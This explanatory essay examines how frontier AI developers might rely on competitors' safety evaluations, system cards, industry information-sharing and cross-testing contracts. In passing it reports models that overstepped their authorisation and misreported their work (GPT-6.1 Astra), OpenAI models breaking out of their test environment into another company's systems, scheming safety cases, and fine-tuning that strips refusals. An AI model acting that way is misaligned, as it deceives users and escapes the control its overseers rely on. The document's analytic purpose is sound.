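# Relying on a competitor's safety evaluations and release decisions in frontier AI

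## The decision and the evidence behind it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and they publish some of the results. A developer relies on a competitor when it changes what it tests, protects or releases because of the competitor's results or releases. This has some merit because good tests are slow and expensive, and a danger found in one company's model may well appear in another's. But the competitor has a product to sell, and it tested a different model under conditions that outsiders only partly know.

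Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in June 2026, before releasing Claude Fable 5. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of models, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It planned to widen access only if it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model: refusals, filters, monitoring, and security for the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. One reason for concern was a test in which a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race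 to the top* (2026).

OpenAI had meanwhile developed models of similar ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete, and in February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend. OpenAI was rolling out its cyber-capable models under an arrangement that Axios likened to Anthropic's. So Anthropic had a model ready for the public and could see that a competitor had built, tested and begun to distribute comparable models.

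### Four uses of a competitor's evidence

In its launch announcement, Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by citing its own tests and new safeguards. It did not cite OpenAI's conduct as a reason, though it could have tried to. A developer can use the news of a competitor's release in four quite different ways, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest way to rely on a competitor's evaluation or release decision is to treat it as a warning to test for something. OpenAI gave its competitors such a warning in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted as saying that the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorization, and that it fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Any developer training a similar model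 could check for the same faults.

A bolder developer could use the competitor's tests in place of its own, arguing that it doesn't need to repeat them because OpenAI tested a model this strong and thought it fit to release.

A developer could also treat a competitor's release as a reason to lower its own safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests, and said they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This is a real drawback for customers, who can go elsewhere. If a competitor ran looser filters on an equally able model, somebody at Anthropic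 could argue that attackers already have the ability and that strict filters add little protection. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, rather than its total risk.

A developer can also slow down because a competitor's conduct suggests that the competitor will hold back. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic withhold its own new top models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents such conduct as an example meant to get the rest of the industry to follow.

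A competitor considering whether to follow Anthropic would first have to establish what Anthropic had stopped, because a delayed release and delayed training have very different implications for its own launch plans. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to the release of the latest model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the six weeks applied to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic had moved from November to January, and the pause in releases was separate.

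### From test to release

The strength of a competitor's release as evidence depends on what happened before it. Most frontier developers work from a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment.

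OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow step by step. OpenAI was looking to revise it by August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI starts by defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It considers how a model could cause such harm through biology and chemistry, through cyberattacks, or by speeding up AI research, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets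 given only the goal.

Capability evaluations then test what the model can do. A model may fail a test because the testers did not put enough effort into elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability with prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and the number of attempts it gets. OpenAI aims to test with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways round the refusals. It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the world. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements* include a commitment to full elicitation, so a low score from one company can rest on much less effort than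 a low score from another.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order what it calls deep dives, such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or work by a third-party assessor (an organisation other than the developer and its competitors that tests models or checks claims about them).

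Alignment evaluations instead test whether a model tends to deceive users, overstep its instructions or help with misuse when it has the choice. Their results alone can decide a release, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Jain said that the model was worse than its predecessor on deception and would push ahead without asking permission.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, which can either rule on whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report covering how the deployment could lead to harm, which safeguard addresses each route, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains. Anthropic's evidence for Fable 5 is an example of what can support such claims. In a bug bounty, outsiders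 spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, and did not find one. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief first session.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them. A competitor's release is therefore a formal factor in OpenAI's decision. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

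In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stages a model has gone through at OpenAI since then. It moves from sealed-off research to use by employees and then by customers, and needs a safety review before each move. A competitor that hears of a launch sees only the last stage, and doesn't know how long employees had already been using the model or how many versions failed before release.

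### Who sees what

The Safety Advisory Group sees both reports. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive material. If the developer engages third-party assessors, they see what it gives them. California law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework describing how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

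Competitors, like the public, get the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each area and its reasons for deploying, and to describing the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. That is reasonable, since a full account of a bioweapons test would help people who want to misuse it, but the card can therefore be least detailed on the points a competitor would most like to check.

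The card is also not always a complete account of one model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a 29 October 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card, and covers GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Readers have to know which version a result belongs to. Competitors may also share findings privately or do cross-testing, in which two developers run their own tests on each other's models.

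### Why a warning needs less proof than a reassurance

A competitor's report that its model can do something dangerous is stronger evidence than a report that it cannot, even when the same people wrote both with the same care. One genuine success is enough to show that the model has the ability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation was weak, and a reader of the system card often cannot tell which.

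Wrongly trusting a competitor's reassurance can also do far more harm than wrongly heeding its warning. Let *p* be the probability that the developer's own model has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm from releasing it without the right safeguards, and *C* the cost of a test that would reveal the ability in time. The test is worth running whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm is a thousand times the cost of the test, that threshold is one in a thousand. A warning justifies the test if it leaves *p* above the threshold, which even a sketchy report could do. To justify skipping the test, a reassurance has to leave the developer more than 99.9% sure that its own model lacks the ability. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure *H* well, but the result holds as long as the harm is far greater than the cost of the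 test.

Developers already act on warnings from their own tests before the evidence is conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that OpenAI switched on its High safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they were needed. Anthropic also applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused every activity involving GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it called its assessment preliminary. About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had led the company to place the model at Critical. If those evaluations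 had shown that the model was below Critical, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work.

A competitor's warning is weaker evidence than a warning from a developer's own tests, because it concerns another model. It can still meet a threshold this low, but the threshold depends on the response. An extra test costs little, while a delay of several months loses revenue and keeps the model from people who would use it well, including those who defend computer systems. That higher cost raises *C* in the formula, so a delay requires stronger evidence. It is usually sensible for the developer to run a test in response to the competitor's warning, then use the result to decide whether to delay.

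A reassurance calls for much fuller evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one concerned whether a Google DeepMind model was able to scheme against its developers. Reviewers need at least the exact version of the model, the evidence relied upon and an account of what would overturn the conclusion. If the case depends on evaluations, they also need the full test design and the reasons for thinking that the tests measure the danger in question. A developer that wants to replace its own tests with a competitor's needs all of this, and must also show that the conclusion holds for its own model.

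Lowering safeguards requires still more evidence. The developer must know that the competitor's model has the ability and that its protections are weaker, and must then show that a second poorly guarded model would add little to the danger. OpenAI's wording reflects this difference. It tightened controls on Astra on the basis of "cannot rule out", but it allows itself to relax safeguards because of a competitor only if it can "rigorously confirm" the competitor's conduct and further conditions are met.

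Predicting that a competitor will show restraint requires different evidence from assessing what a model can do, because the prediction is about the company's behavior. Test results help only so far as they show why the competitor stopped. The rest depends on what the competitor has promised, on what terms, and what it stands to lose by waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the developer that slowed down will have lost some of its competitive position to one that did not and that may be less careful.

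Someone deciding how far to rely on a competitor therefore has a series of questions to answer, in roughly this order:

1. Does the competitor's finding apply to the model at hand, given the differences in training, tools, safeguards and users?
2. What evidence can the developer get, from published reports, sharing agreements or contracts for access?
3. Can it test the competitor's model directly, and what would it learn?
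4. Do the two companies' results measure the same thing on the same scale?
5. Who other than the competitor can confirm them?
6. How far should a favourable report, or the bare fact of a release, change the developer's estimate of the danger?
7. If the competitor's safeguards are weaker, may the developer lower its own?
8. Will the competitor in fact hold back, and what happens if it does not?
9. For which uses, then, is reliance justified, and what would bring it to an end?

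## Which findings carry over to the model at hand

A competitor's finding describes one version of one model, run under one set of conditions. How much of it applies to a developer's model depends on whether the developer trained that model separately, built it by modifying the competitor's model, or took the competitor's model unchanged to sell on its own cloud.

### A separately trained model

If OpenAI reports that a new model scored low on tests of biological weapons knowledge, Anthropic can't assume that its own model of similar general ability would also score low. The two companies use different training data and methods, and models with equal average scores can differ widely on a particular skill. For example, OpenAI may have filtered dangerous biology papers out of its training data, and Anthropic may not have. Results about refusals carry over even less than results about ability,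 because each company uses its own refusal training and filters.

Anthropic could still save some effort by reusing OpenAI's threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, what steps they would take and where an AI model would help them. If growing a pathogen is harder for an amateur than finding the instructions, that is true whichever model the amateur uses. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls such knowledge "model-independent information". Its safety and security chapter is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to gather this information from incident databases, forecasts and studies of what other companies' models can do, and to use it when they design their own tests.

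Anthropic could also run OpenAI's tests on its own model instead of inventing new ones, but it would have to check that they still measure the same thing. If OpenAI has published the questions, Anthropic's model may have seen the answers in training. A test that relies on reading a model's written reasoning is of little use on a model that writes down less of it. The final Code recognises the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure. An earlier draft was less supportive, and Hugging Face's *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) criticised it for discouraging companies from sharing evaluations and related data.

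Newly discovered failures in a competitor's model, such as those that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, are worth testing for in one's own. Under the Code (Samwald et al.), a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can oblige a developer to update the risk report on its own model, and to review its whole safety framework if the incident suggests that its own risks are unacceptable. A model counts as similar if the developer assumes, from whatever public or private information it has, that the model's abilities, tendencies and tools are materially similar to those of its own. This is a low bar, and the Code sets a much higher one, described below, for a developer that wants to treat its model as safe because another model is.

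A competitor's success also proves that an ability is attainable. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks, any third developer with similar resources had reason to expect the same of its next model, though not proof that its current model had already done so. Developers that sign the Code have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may use forecasts made jointly with other companies. If a competitor has just reached the next tier, a developer should usually move its own estimate to an earlier date.

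### A modified version of a competitor's model

A developer can modify a competitor's model if the competitor has published the weights or sells fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The competitor's results describe the model before those changes. If the competitor found a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that its own version still has it, since a little extra training rarely removes knowledge for good. But the developer can't assume that its version still reliably refuses harmful requests, even if the competitor found that the original did.

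*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo followed nearly any harmful instruction after being fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, which was done through OpenAI's own paid service for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the price is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay today. The result on harmless data is still a reason for honest developers to test the models they tune, because a team that tunes a competitor's model to write better insurance letters could remove some of the model's refusals without noticing.

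Some of the competitor's test results remain more reliable after fine-tuning than others. If the competitor measured the model's knowledge of biology on a version trained never to refuse, the score doesn't change when fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. But a low score on the ordinary version may only show that the model declined to answer, so it is useless once those refusals are gone.

Samwald and colleagues give further training, access to additional tools and more computing power during use as examples of changes that can undermine an earlier finding that a model is safe enough. A developer that makes such a change on purpose, and thereby undermines the finding, must finish a new risk assessment before it releases the changed version. It need not repeat the parts of the old assessment that still fit. Each kind of change puts different results in doubt:

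| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | Refusals of harmful requests | Misuse and jailbreak tests on the exact version for release |
| Fine-tuning on biology or computer security | Low ability in that field, as well as refusals | Capability evaluations in that field with full elicitation, and misuse tests |
| New tools, such as a browser or the means to run code | Any score obtained without the tools | Capability evaluations with the tools connected, and tests of whether the model oversteps its instructions |
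| Longer memory or more computing power per task | Failure on long tasks | Tasks long enough to use the extra memory or power |
| Different filters or monitoring | Any result that depended on the competitor's filters | Attacks on the whole system as customers will get it |

Testing more than once is also sensible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests possible points for a fresh assessment, including the start and end of each fine-tuning phase and just before a model gets network access or new tools.

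EU law requires much less of most companies that modify another company's model. Under the AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A developer modifying a competitor's closed model may not know how much computation that was. If it can't estimate the amount either, the threshold for the most advanced models becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the original was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer that can't estimate the amount therefore faces a lower threshold than one that knows it.

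A modifier that crosses the threshold with one of the most advanced models takes on all the duties concerning systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that it must also notify the Commission. Its paperwork on training data and copyright only has to cover the modification. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by that developer never creates a new model in law, so the developer's existing duties continue.

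Computation is a reasonable proxy for how much new ability a modifier has added to a model, but a poor one for how much protection it has removed. Training on ten examples takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so a modifier could remove a competitor's safeguards and still be far below the threshold at which it would owe the AI Office a risk assessment as a provider. It might have other duties as the maker of an AI product. Whatever the law requires, the modifier has to repeat the tests whose results the change calls into question to find out whether its version is safe.

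### A competitor's model on one's own cloud

In October 2026 Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to selected business customers. These models compete directly with Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's exclusive distribution arrangement with Microsoft had expired in April, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*, and OpenAI had already begun selling through Amazon.

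OpenAI's capability results apply directly here, provided Google is offering the version OpenAI tested. Google supplies the systems around the model. Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026) reports that Google runs the OpenAI models on dedicated infrastructure, passes every query through an isolated gateway, and connects the models to customers' audit logs and identity management. Google also promises that prompts and outputs will stay within the customer's data perimeter and will never be used to train foundation models, according to JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade* (2026).

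These controls govern who uses the model and where their data goes. They don't show what an authorised customer can do with the model, whether it deceives people or how easily someone can get round its refusals. Google has to rely on OpenAI for all of that unless it runs its own tests. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) covers data handling, billing and access, and does not mention safety tests by Google. Google may well have run some, since coverage of a product launch wouldn't be expected to mention them.

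The EU's AI Act leaves most of the responsibility with OpenAI. When one company develops a model and another builds it into a product for the EU market, the developer keeps the duties that concern the model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The other company is responsible for its product. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties that concern models by requesting documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrections and issuing fines.

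Even so, an unchanged model may be less well protected on a host's cloud, because a developer's safeguards often include filters and monitoring that run outside the model, on the developer's own servers. The host has to find out whether each safeguard also works on its cloud, and who responds when one raises an alarm. Google plans to offer zero data retention, meaning it would not keep customers' requests after processing them. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it would also make it harder to catch someone who splits an attack into many harmless-looking requests.

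OpenAI needs to know how people use its models on Google's cloud. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told companies in July 2026 that analysis of real use can form part of the monitoring that the Code requires after release. When people use the models through Google's gateway, OpenAI may not be able to see that use without Google's help. OpenAI also relies on Google to protect the weights on Google's machines. Google intends to add Confidential Compute, which shields data inside the hardware while a program is using it, and the Code lists confidential computing among its measures for protecting weights.

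Google has a financial reason to keep selling a competitor's model. Cloud companies usually take a cut of what they sell, and the sums can be large. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a filing that CNA cites. A host that found a serious fault in a competitor's model would lose income by withdrawing it. Google would lose less than OpenAI, though, because it could offer those customers Gemini.

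Google also intends to bring OpenAI's models into Gemini for business and into Antigravity, its tool for software developers, where they will work with instructions and tools that Google has chosen. OpenAI's results for a model alone won't establish how it behaves in those products, and Google is best placed to test them.

### The Code's rules on reference models

The Code has a formal procedure for a developer that wants to do less work because its model resembles one already found safe. In the third draft, from March 2025, the procedure covered "safely derived models". METR explained in its template that a developer making a minor modification to a model it has already assessed may skip some or all of the process if the reasons for thinking the original safe clearly apply to the new version. The final Code, published in July 2025, replaced the term with "similarly safe or safer model",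 and METR (2025) changed the heading in its template to match.

The change matters for anyone relying on a competitor, because the new model no longer has to descend from the old one. In principle a developer could train its own model from scratch and compare it with a competitor's. The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons and not on cyberattacks. The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model", for which Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

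1. The model went on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office.
2. The developer relying on the model has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

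The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into the reference model if it built that model itself or has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment on it, "including the model parameters" (the weights).

A competitor's closed model will almost always fail the visibility condition. If Anthropic wanted to use GPT-6 Astra as a reference, it would have the system card and whatever it could learn as a customer, but not the weights. It could argue that the Code presumes visibility for those who have the weights but doesn't strictly rule out others. It would then have to show that it knew enough about Astra's architecture and safeguards without the weights, and leave a wide safety margin for what it didn't know. An argument based on a public system card is unlikely to satisfy a regulator.

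The remaining conditions would also be hard to meet. Anthropic could not easily confirm what OpenAI had sent to the AI Office, because the Office treats reports as confidential and developers publish at most a summary. Anthropic would also have to explain why the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models was not a reasonable ground for doubt.

Open weights help, but they aren't enough for the presumption. A full risk assessment may also require earlier test results, information about training data, and a version of the model with few safeguards. Google wouldn't qualify just because GPT-6 models run on its machines, since hosting a model doesn't give a company the right to inspect it. A competitor could qualify under a contract that gave it full access, including to the weights, but few companies would sell a rival that much access.

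Once it has a reference model, the developer must show three things about its own:

1. After it has gone through the process of identifying risks, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark, and these benchmarks are at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
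3. It knows of no difference between the models, including in their tools and safeguards, that could foreseeably bring a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The Code exempts a developer that meets these conditions from four commitments. The developer doesn't have to hire outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report to the AI Office. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer also doesn't have to send the Office an updated report every six months. However much a competitor discloses, the developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks on its own model, and justify the comparison in its report.

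Under the strict visibility condition, a small developer with good reason to think its model is weaker than a well-known one may still have to pay for outside evaluations that find nothing. The condition is worth having anyway, because the relief is mostly from outside scrutiny. Without the condition, a developer could avoid independent tests by pointing to a competitor's model it had never been able to examine. If a competitor's model lost its safe status after an incident, every developer relying on it would have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

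### Equal scores with a new tool or a longer memory

Suppose a developer compares a new model with one of its own older models, so visibility is not an issue. The older model could only answer questions within a single conversation, and it passed the full assessment. The new model scores no higher on any benchmark, but it can log in to a customer's servers, run commands there, and remember its work for several weeks.

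The developer first has to check how it obtained these scores before taking reassurance from them. The Code requires tests to match the model's expected use, including its tools, so the comparison doesn't count if the developer ran the benchmarks without server access. If it repeats them with access and the scores are still level, the benchmarks may be too short to reveal the difference, since a twenty-minute task can't show what a model does with three weeks of memory.

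For cyberattacks, the developer can't meet the first requirement, because the new model could cause harm in a materially different way, regardless of the scores. The older model could explain an attack to a person, who would then have to carry it out. The new model could carry out the attack itself on a machine it had permission to use, and perhaps move from there to other machines.

Loss of control raises a similar problem. A model that remembers its work can continue a harmful plan from one day to the next, or act on a malicious instruction planted in its memory a week earlier. The developer would also struggle to show that no known difference could foreseeably increase the risk. The Code lists access to tools and the ability to plan over long periods among its sources of systemic risk.

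The result for biological weapons could be different. If the servers hold accounting software and the model knows no more biology than before, the developer may be able to show that server access adds nothing to this risk. The developer would need to examine memory more closely, because it could help someone through a laboratory project lasting several weeks. The developer might then keep the exemption from outside evaluation for biology while hiring evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control. It would lose the exemption from six-monthly updates, because that exemption requires the model to qualify on every risk.

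The developer could also release a version without server access or long memory. Samwald and colleagues apply these comparisons to a single version of a model, so the restricted version might qualify even if the full version does not. If the developer later switched those features on, it would have to make the comparison again.

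## Getting the evidence: published reports, sharing agreements and access contracts

A developer that wants to compare its model with a competitor's can get evidence in three main ways. It can read what the competitor publishes, mostly the system card. It can join an agreement to exchange findings confidentially with other companies. It can also sign a contract that lets it run its own tests on the competitor's model.

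| Channel | What the developer gets | When it arrives | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The competitor's own results and its reasons for release | With the release | Raw results, full test methods, details that could help attackers |
| Sharing agreement | Warnings about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous abilities | Whenever a member chooses to share | Any duty to share, and results showing that a model is safe |
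| Access contract | Results of the developer's own tests | On dates the contract sets | The weights, the training data and often unreleased models |

A competitor chooses what to put in its system card and what to share in confidence, so a reader can infer little from an omission. An access contract lets the developer relying on the evidence ask its own questions, so it is the most informative of these channels and the hardest to agree on.

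### What system cards leave out

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful guide to the gaps in what companies publish. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June.

One set of grades for risk assessment covers how companies test for dangerous abilities, how openly they describe their methods for eliciting those abilities, and whether outsiders check the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. A developer looking for published tests to rely on will therefore find middling records at three companies and poor ones at the other six.

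The index describes large gaps in xAI's capability evaluations, including no data on whether its models can speed up AI research. The institute also looked for a procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision and found none. A competitor that took an xAI launch as a sign that the model had passed its tests would be assuming that such a procedure exists.

The better-documented companies have gaps too. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff use a model widely. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, so a system card is little help in judging whether somebody could steal the model.

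To fill some of these gaps, the institute sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, including some about outside testers and their financial ties to the developer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and the institute published their answers in full. Anyone planning to rely on one of these five companies would benefit from reading its answers alongside its system cards. But the institute could not verify what the companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

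The institute also admits that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral's failing grade may mean that the company tested little or that it published little, and in either case other developers have few results to reuse.

System cards also arrive late. If a competitor discovers a dangerous ability in January and releases the model in June, other developers learn of the ability from the card in June, when they may already have trained similar models. A developer may never publish a card for a model it doesn't release. The public account of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, for example, came from remarks by OpenAI's head of safety systems in the press.

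### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Companies can warn each other sooner in private. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers, the companies whose published evidence is weakest.

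The agreement covers three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who might try and how.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, to carry out cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

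The last category is the most useful for reliance. A member that found a new ability in a model during training could tell the others months before launch, and they could test their own models for it. But members are not obliged to share this, and a company with a lead has an obvious reason to wait.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared the information covered by the agreement, and gave security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. None of these examples is a finding about what a particular model can do, so it is unclear how much members tell each other about their models' dangerous abilities.

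The update does not give the number of items shared, their dates or the companies involved. It also doesn't state whether any warning arrived before a release or changed one. The Forum's May 2026 brief credits the first year of sharing with concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any. Some secrecy is sensible, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings each year and the typical delay before members received them without helping anyone attack a model.

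The Frontier Model Forum publishes a list of what members may do with the information they receive. Permitted uses include designing safety evaluations, strengthening safeguards, detecting misuse, preparing for incidents, fixing flaws in their own systems and informing their safety policies. Every use must serve safety or security. A member that received a competitor's jailbreak collection could therefore run it against its own model, but it would have a hard time justifying using the collection to argue that the competitor's safeguards were weak and that the member could lower its own.

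By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The arrangement resembles how security companies swap information about attackers. It was probably easier to start than an exchange of capability findings, because the companies share a commercial interest in stopping copiers and a report about an attacker reveals little about the sender's weaknesses.

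In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Neither report indicates that they would open their models to each other's testers.

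### The proposed OpenAI–Anthropic contract

OpenAI and Anthropic did consider such a step. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the companies had discussed a cross-testing agreement before that summer's security incidents. Other outlets relayed the terms:

- The agreement would have been legally binding.
- Each company would have received access to the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a report from a Chinese financial news service, adds that unreleased models were excluded.
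- Each would have looked for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers in the other's models.
- Neither would have kept the other's data from the tests.

The outlets disagree about what happened to the talks. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, describes them as past, with lawyers for both companies working to finalise the agreement early in 2026. A person familiar with the talks told The Information that it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the negotiations as ongoing and says the details might still change. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal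 for unknown reasons.

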